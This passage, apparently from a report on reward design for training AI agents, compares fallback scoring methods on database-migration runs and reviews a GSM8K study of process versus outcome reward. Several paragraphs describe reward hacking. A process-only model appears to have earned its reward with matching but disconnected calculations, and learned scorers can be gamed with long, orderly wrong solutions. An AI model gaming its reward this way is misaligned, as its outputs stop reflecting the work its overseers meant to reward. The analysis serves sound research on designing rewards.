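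The researchers also replaced the exploration scores with random numbers. These provided a training signal too, but success on the household tasks fell to 83.6%, below the 86.7% achieved without any fallback. Variation within a group is therefore necessary for learning, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns something useful. Even the real scores were a weak guide to progress. When the researchers resumed 246 pairs of failed runs, the run in each pair that had explored more succeeded 4.47% of the time and the other 3.25%, a difference that could easily be chance.

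Scoring a run by its new observations would be a poor fallback after a data loss, because an agent that wiped a second server would also observe something new. Harmful runs need to be ranked by the precautions the agent took or by the amount of damage.

The next table compares the methods on groups that contain both careful and careless migrations.

| Method | Every run loses the data | Some runs lose it | No run loses it |
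| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | Favours care | A careful loss keeps its credit | Favours care |
| Voiding rule | No signal | A careful loss forfeits its credit | Favours care |
| Separate scales | Favours care | A careful loss keeps its credit | Favours care |
| Comparing failures with failures | Favours care | Care ranks the losing runs | Favours care |
| Filtering by agreement | No signal | Drops careful losses first if there are enough losses | No signal |
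| Fallback to process scores | Favours care | Ignores care | No signal |

Agrawal and colleagues don't apply the fallback to groups in which every answer is right, because the model has already solved those problems. That reasoning doesn't hold for rare harms, because careless migrations often keep the data by luck. A developer who uses the fallback for such a task should therefore also apply it to groups in which no run lost data.

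### When process reward alone did best

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* reports a result that seems to contradict most of these experiments. It used weighted sums of process and outcome rewards to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a deduction for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

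| Weight on process | Weight on outcome | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Process reward alone beat every mixture, and accuracy rose with the process reward's weight except at 0.1, where the mixture did worse than outcome reward alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the dip at 0.1 may be noise. Li and Shi saw an apparent 2.4-fold gain in training speed in one of their pilot runs, but it reversed when they repeated the experiment. The 10-point gap between process reward alone and outcome reward alone is large enough to take more seriously, but it also needs to be replicated.

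Different kinds of process reward probably explain much of the disagreement. Ye et al. and Agrawal et al. used learned scorers, which a model can exploit by writing long or orderly solutions that are wrong. Here, a program compared the steps with known calculations. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer, so the process reward already included part of the outcome reward. It also gave partial credit to wrong solutions, which helps a small model that often fails. A model that solves most of the problems would produce fewer groups made up entirely of failures, so the advantage might shrink.

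Higher accuracy didn't mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on process alone were logically sound, compared with 40% for outcome alone and 60% for the mixture with a process weight of 0.9. The process-only solutions were also the furthest from the reference length. The paper's measurements contradict its abstract on both points. The process-only model may have earned the reward by producing many matching calculations without connecting them properly.

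A wrong answer to a word problem also harms nobody, so the reward has little to encourage beyond matching the reference steps. In the database example, a reward based only on precautions would give 3 points to every careful migration, including those that lose the data. The agent would learn to make backups and do dry runs, but it would accept a migration with a 90% risk of data loss as readily as one with a 2% risk.
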